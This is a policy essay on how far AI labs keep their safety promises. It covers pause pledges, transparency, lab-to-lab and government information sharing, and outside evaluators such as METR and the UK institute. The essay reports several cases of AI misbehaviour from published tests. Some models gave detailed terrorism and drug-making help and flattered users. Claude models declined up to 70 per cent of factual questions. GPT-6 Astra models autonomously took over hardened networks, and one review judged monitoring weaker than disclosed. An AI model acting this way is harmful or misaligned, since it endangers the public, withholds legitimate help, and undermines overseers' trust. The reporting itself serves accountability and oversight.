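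On that last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 and hasn't yet broken its promise. It had also expected several teams to contribute, so work outside Superalignment might count towards the total. But OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show this, and it closed the team it was relying on most, which makes the charitable reading hard to believe.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the chips would have moved from one group of its researchers to another. Outsiders might have gained better safety methods, but OpenAI's share of the world's compute would have stayed the same.

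### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

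Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
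- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The risk that competitors would continue was just as real in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had hoped that its rivals and governments would adopt similar limits before the most difficult thresholds arrived. Its argument is therefore a reasonable explanation of why the policy failed, but it also shows how little outsiders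 could rely on the original promise.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and to grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

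Anthropic had changed a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for level four but not the detailed warning tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main version history.

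A company can avoid breaking a promise by amending it before it falls due. Anthropic publishes old versions of its commitments and marks what changed, which at least lets outsiders notice such amendments. In October 2024 the company also reported several small lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late.

Anthropic's Seoul commitment to hold back a model in extreme cases remains in place. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a lab could weaken its framework without openly withdrawing from the Seoul commitments.

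### The wider retreat and the recent delays

Other leading labs have also loosened their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

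For the institute's latest index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C (2.28 and 2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any area was a B+, for information sharing. On existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely powerful AI, no company scored above a D+.

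These grades reflect the panel's view of what a safe company should do, which covers more than keeping its promises. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI. Its finding about the pause pledges is more useful here than the grades, because anyone can check it against successive versions of the labs' policies.

Labs have also slowed down when no promise required it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune reported. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei called the delay substantial because American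 labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay shows that a company can act cautiously after giving up a formal commitment to do so, but outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to continue. Amodei has asked for a law that would block the training or release of sufficiently capable models without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would also bind his competitors and would answer the objection Anthropic raised in February.

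### When a promise becomes a duty

Governments have begun to require some of what the labs once volunteered. These are the main laws as they stood in early December 2026:

| Law | Timing | What it requires of the companies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
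| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models |

SB 53 affects the promises most directly. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it may apply to claims outside the framework.

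Enforcing companies' commitments gives them a reason to write weaker ones. A lab that writes "we will pause" creates a duty it could later violate, so it takes less risk by writing "we may consider pausing." SB 53 requires a company to explain any material change to its framework, but doesn't stop it from making one. Anthropic already keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to meet legal requirements, so it can put more ambitious plans in the voluntary document and narrower duties in the legal one.

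The RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and SB 53 uses the same revenue figure for its framework requirement. Young competitors below the threshold avoid the cost of compliance, even if they build a very dangerous model. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue, so publicity and the risk of further legal trouble may deter it more.

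Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to do so. An auditor could detect that a company is ignoring its framework even if its public documents look impeccable, which Wang and colleagues' method can't do. But no audit is due until 2028, and Congress could override all three state laws before then, for example by passing the federal bill that Anthropic drafted.

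Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not. Signing gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, but they don't have to publish it in full. Mistral, which signed the code, could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still break its Seoul promise to the public.

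The EU can also impose much larger fines, of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or updated safety frameworks with more detail as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The timing suggests that binding rules had an effect, but the labs might have revised their policies anyway as their models improved. The institute also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

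Existing American consumer law might make some promises enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. If a lab tells customers that independent experts test every model before release, and then releases one without that test, the FTC could argue that the company misled people about something that mattered to their choice. State attorneys general could make similar arguments under their own consumer laws.

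In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order that restricted its conduct. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The penalty came only after the second breach because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind.

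Safety promises would be harder to enforce than a claim about who can see a user's photographs. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and probably few people chose ChatGPT because OpenAI had reserved compute for alignment research. It also isn't obviously deceptive for a company to announce a pause policy in 2023 and openly withdraw it in 2026, though continuing to advertise the policy after abandoning it might be. No court appears to have decided whether breaking commitments like those made at the White House or in Seoul is deceptive.

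Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors could also sue if a misleading account of its safety work affected the share price. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors would be suing over their own losses, however, and a court could compensate them without ordering Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause.

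## What is published and shared, and who can use it

A lab can keep its promise to share safety work and still give most people little they can use. It may publish a paper, warn a few rivals or brief a government in private. Public sharing is the easiest to measure, and it appears to have declined in 2025.

### What the public can read

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and chips; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The team gathered the information itself for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

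The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and not far above the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

Changes in the method probably explain part of the fall. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI. In 2024 every company in the Index had written its own report, and companies that do so score considerably higher. But Meta and OpenAI wrote reports in both years and still fell sharply. Of the six companies in all three editions, these two scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers in 2025, stopped disclosing the training compute and energy use it had reported a year earlier.

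The companies' omissions matter more for concentration. They disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. A competitor needs the data and compute figures to estimate what catching up would cost. A regulator needs usage figures to see how far hospitals or schools depend on one supplier. One indicator covers how a company divides its compute among its teams, which would show how much of OpenAI's compute went to safety research.

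Most companies publish tests of what their models can do and what risks they pose, but outsiders can rarely reproduce them. The public therefore learns more about how a model behaves than about how it was made, even from some companies that let anyone download their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81.

### Research that stays inside the labs

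The amount of safety research the labs never publish is harder to establish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Their count is more than two years old and can't include unpublished work.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lab researchers Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) discuss tests of whether a model tends to take harmful actions that nobody wanted. They write that a significant fraction of this work happens inside companies like Anthropic and "either isn't published or is published with significant delays".

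The labs have also become more secretive about research in general. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring more internal review before publication.

Both cases mainly concern information that would help a competitor build a better model. Labs may have tightened their rules for safety papers too, but this is less certain. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because they rarely hear about papers that a lab has blocked.

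### What the labs tell one another

Labs share some unpublished information with each other. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and attempts to break into models or manipulate them. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Only member companies receive the information.

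By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate biologist or an attacker. The update doesn't give the number of warnings members exchanged or list the flaws they fixed as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, as a contributor points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of unpublished safety research.

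*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists six Forum members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. A developer such as xAI may therefore get the Forum's warnings before any university does.

The same online contributor suggests that labs could use the Forum to share safety research with one another without publishing it. Company lawyers might approve this more readily because it would pose less risk to the company's reputation. More research would then reach people who can apply it, but nearly all of them would work for leading labs. A lab that had already shared a result privately might also feel less need to publish it.

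One exchange of information may protect the leading labs' advantage. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation (training on their models' answers) by Chinese companies. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the company that copied them then releases its own model openly, anyone can misuse it.

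That is a real safety concern, but distillation is also a cheap way for a lab with few chips to catch up. As the leading labs get better at stopping it, capability will probably become more concentrated.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, many about harmful requests, and had another model score the answers.

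OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks or making drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while the OpenAI models answered more often but also gave more false answers.

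OpenAI learned fairly little from Anthropic's tests of its models. The tests confirmed OpenAI's own finding that its reasoning models were the most robust, and most of the problems they exposed were in areas OpenAI was already working on. Tests of unfamiliar scenarios, such as whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to journalists, were more useful. OpenAI also concluded that labs need more standard software for running one another's tests. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools.

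Neither company gave up any of its technical lead in the exchange. Each tested the other's models through the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed, without needing the other's weights or training methods. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The models were already on the market, so the results came too late to delay their release. Still, both labs published what they found, which makes this exchange more useful to outsiders than a warning that stays inside the Forum.

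In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane announced cooperation with Google DeepMind and Anthropic but gave reporters no details of what it involved, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report.

### What governments hear in private

Labs also share unpublished information with governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early results from internal red-teaming. Such briefings may be informal, and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. Meserole says many frontier developers already have such voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI.

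He asked Congress for clear guidance on when the government might have to make this information public. A company will probably tell an agency less if a competitor could later obtain the notes. But as long as the briefings stay secret, a start-up benefits only if the agency acts on them, such as by issuing a public warning.

### How far a published method closes the gap

Suppose a lab's output equals its compute multiplied by the quality of its methods. A leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 1, and both start with methods of quality 1. Someone then discovers a method that doubles output.

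| Who has the method | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Only the leader | 200 | 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Both, because one of them published it | 200 | 2 | 100 to 1 |
| Only the follower | 100 | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| Both, but it needs at least 10 units of compute to work | 200 | 1 | 200 to 1 |

If the leader publishes its method, the ratio falls from 200 to 1 back to 100 to 1. The follower now knows everything the leader knows, but the gap in compute is unchanged. Publication matters more to a close rival, since a lab with 50 units of compute would go from a quarter of the leader's output to half.

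When the follower makes a discovery itself, it can halve the leader's advantage by keeping the method secret, but if it publishes, the leader gains 100 units of output and the follower gains nothing. Universities publish most of what they find, while companies can read all of it and keep their own best results secret, so open science by small groups may help the largest labs most.

Secrecy could also matter more as discoveries accumulate. If the leader made seven such discoveries in a row and published none of them, its methods would be 128 times as good as the follower's, and its lead in knowledge would be larger than its lead in compute.

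The model is crude because real methods don't work equally well at every scale, and a follower can rent compute or find a cheaper approach. It also treats every method as a way to raise output, but some safety methods only prevent harm. If the leader publishes one of those, both labs become safer and the ratio stays at 100 to 1.

### Safety methods that also improve models

In practice, some safety methods raise output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the technique in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3 and found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

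A small lab that learned such a method would gain far more than safety. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI similarly concluded that reasoning helps with both capability and safety.

Other precautions make a model less useful, at least in the short run. For example, a model that avoids many errors by declining 70 per cent of the questions on a test also gives far fewer answers. Labs have little commercial reason to hide a precaution like that. They have a much stronger reason to hide safety methods that also improve their products, and those methods would help a follower most. OpenAI published its work on human feedback despite this incentive, but neither the Forum's agreement nor the 2023 commitments oblige companies to share such methods.

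### Work that outsiders can read but not repeat

Published safety research is also of limited use to people who lack access to the models or enough compute. For example, Anthropic's misuse scores from the 2025 exchange are averages over about 1,250 conversations, which a university could probably afford to run. But the agent that held those conversations ran on a version of Claude Opus 4 that the public can't use, which was trained to be helpful but didn't get the usual training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had also relaxed some of its filters for the tests.

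Anthropic has been releasing some of its test materials, including an agent of this kind. A university could run the agent on a different model and use it to examine any open-weight system. Repeating the tests on OpenAI's models under the same conditions would be much harder.

Compute is the main obstacle to training tools like Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for studying the company's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 of them in *Gemma Scope*, and training them took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

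Few universities could repeat that work, but anyone can download the finished tools. This kind of release gives small groups the results of compute they don't own, which a paper describing the method would not do. But it depends on open weights, and tools made for Gemma 2 don't let anyone study the internals of Gemini, Google's leading commercial model.

Marciniak notes that groups without industrial-scale compute can still study efficient methods, smaller models and applications. The lack of access therefore most harms research on the strongest systems.

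Outsiders sometimes need information about a company to check what it publishes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Other readers can examine the argument, but to check it properly they would have to know how the company uses and monitors its models day to day.

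### The cryptography findings

Labs sometimes withhold research because publishing it could do harm. In late 2026 Anthropic treated two sets of cryptography findings very differently.

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two standards that should protect data even against quantum computers. Its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum attack that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers during November. The company then published the most important papers in full so that others could test the results.

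The more dangerous findings remain secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They added that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt faster.

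The safety argument for secrecy is strong here because a published attack would help attackers more than defenders until users have switched to the new cryptographic standards. A lab can start repairing its own model as soon as it hears about a jailbreak, but replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

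A halt to the research is much harder to defend. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography. Both companies appear to be continuing their tests, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP news agency report in Khaleej Times.

The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued that caution about disclosure is different from slowing discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but writes that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.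 If the labs stopped looking, an adversary could still find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

The joint statement cites her to defend continued research, and her argument also limits how long the labs can justify secrecy. If others will eventually find the same weaknesses, withholding the details only delays their discovery, and the delay is useful only if people use it to switch.

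For now, two companies and the US government know far more than anyone else about what is wrong. A bank or a small software company has to act on a warning it can't check. The secrecy harms it less than secrecy about a jailbreak would, since it can adopt the new standards without knowing how the attack works. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December, a day after the government's warning, that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard, according to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

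The missing dates are more of a problem. Publishing them might reveal to an adversary how much work the discovery took, but without them nobody outside the companies can judge their claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly. Too much secrecy can also cause trouble. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that Anthropic had caused needless panic by keeping its harmless lattice results quiet for weeks while rumours spread.

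More than 20 cryptographers who formed a group to assess the lattice results have asked the labs to say which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would tell defenders which systems had survived a serious attempt without giving attackers a working method. However, a complete list of the systems that survived would also strongly hint that those missing from it were vulnerable.

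## What safety institutes and outside evaluators gain

Safety institutes and outside evaluators learn things that the labs keep from the public. They may test an unreleased model, run it without its safeguards or read internal records. How much they learn depends on the access each company chooses to give, and they can't stop a release over a bad result.

### What working with an institute means

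A company can claim to work with a safety institute when it only belongs to a consortium. More than 200 organisations joined the consortium that CAISI, under its earlier name, set up in February 2024. Members discuss guidelines and testing methods, but Wang and colleagues' scoring showed that membership does not prove a company shares anything private.

Under a bilateral agreement, a lab gives a government access to its models. That government's safety institute may then test a model before release, when the lab still has time to fix a problem or postpone the launch.

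Continuing access lets an evaluator follow a model through training, internal use and release. A tester who arrives a week before launch will miss most of that.

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five companies.

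The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers learn little about whether a model could write attack code if it refuses to, so they need a version that complies. Staff from other agencies can take part, and a task force of national security specialists regularly gives feedback.

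By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples, and it names none of the evaluated models in its announcement.

CAISI also operates under directives from the commerce secretary rather than a law of its own, so a new secretary could change its task or close it. The companies take part by choice.

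### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has been much better funded than its American counterpart. In 2025 the UK institute's website listed £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, roughly an eighth as much.

Its access to models is still voluntary. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025, but such memoranda aren't normally legally binding. Britain also has less influence over American companies than their own government does.

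Even so, the institute has sometimes tested important models well before most customers could use them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anthropic didn't make models of that class generally available until June, as Dario Amodei recalled in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

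### One test from start to finish

The institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows what such testing can add and when the public hears about it.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its early tests of GPT-6 Astra couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI released the model in early September, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying customers. The company described safety checks that included attempts by outsiders to get past the model's safeguards.

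Irregular, a private security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra that month. It concluded that attackers could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that the model had not broken into fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

AISI published its own results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had hardened Zero Energy, its most difficult simulated company network, and had not planted a way in, yet both models took it over without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

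The models ran with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't turn these off, so OpenAI presumably supplied the access. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal, because in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, although it had clearly improved at finding and exploiting flaws.

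The report came out about three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already public. AISI may have given OpenAI some results earlier, but customers and other governments had to wait. AISI concluded that its findings supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had given both models. As of 5 December, only four days after publication, there was no public sign that the report had changed a release decision.

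AISI still gave outsiders evidence they couldn't get from OpenAI. Before December, they had OpenAI's statement that its model might be critically dangerous and a private firm's finding that hardened targets had withstood attack. They now have a government test in which a hardened network was breached, and AISI openly stated the conditions that made the breach easier.

### Evaluators inside the labs

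In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. According to the passage quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, they should check Anthropic's practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a matching promise days later and said assessors should have "editorial independence".

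In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

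The labs have some reason to fear leaks. METR, the best-known outside evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

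Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | The same as at the second level |

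Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is another partner, but its role is at an earlier stage and it has narrower access and publication rights than METR.

OpenAI has let outsiders in for particular projects, including a three-week test of its internal monitoring, but as of early December there were no public reports of a permanent team there like METR's at Anthropic. The White House Accord's clause on outside auditors gives both companies another reason to make such arrangements, but it doesn't specify how they should work.

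### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. It also disclosed that a filter in its chemical and biological safeguards had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

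METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well.

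That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, because a better model may get past the same safeguards that stopped earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

METR had read a fuller version of Anthropic's report than the public could. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public text would have been too confident in the monitoring and unable to discover the mistake. METR could warn readers about the gap but couldn't show them the examples.

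The review was fairly limited. METR based it on the internal report alone, without the employee-like access announced five days earlier, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that placed so little weight on its safeguards. But it is hard to judge a veto from published reviews, since the public might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

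Private access exposed another discrepancy in November. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

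### Who holds the power

The labs largely decide what evaluators examine. OpenAI brought in two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They got this material only because they noticed it was missing and OpenAI agreed to supply it.

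Evaluators can also depend on labs financially, though METR does so less than commercial auditors. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, but the labs give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so losing a lab's goodwill probably wouldn't threaten its finances.

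Faculty is in a different position, because Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that is at least $400 million a year, more than four times the British institute's 2025 funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, every lab would contribute and someone else would hire the evaluators, so no lab could punish a critical report by ending a contract. SAFA, the standards body that three labs are planning, might also test models, but it would have the same problem unless someone other than the labs controlled its funding.

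Publication rights now vary by evaluator. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without approval, while SecureBio needs approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms until it has established a working relationship with them. This is understandable for a company sharing confidential information with firms it doesn't know well, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable while it is trying to earn more access.

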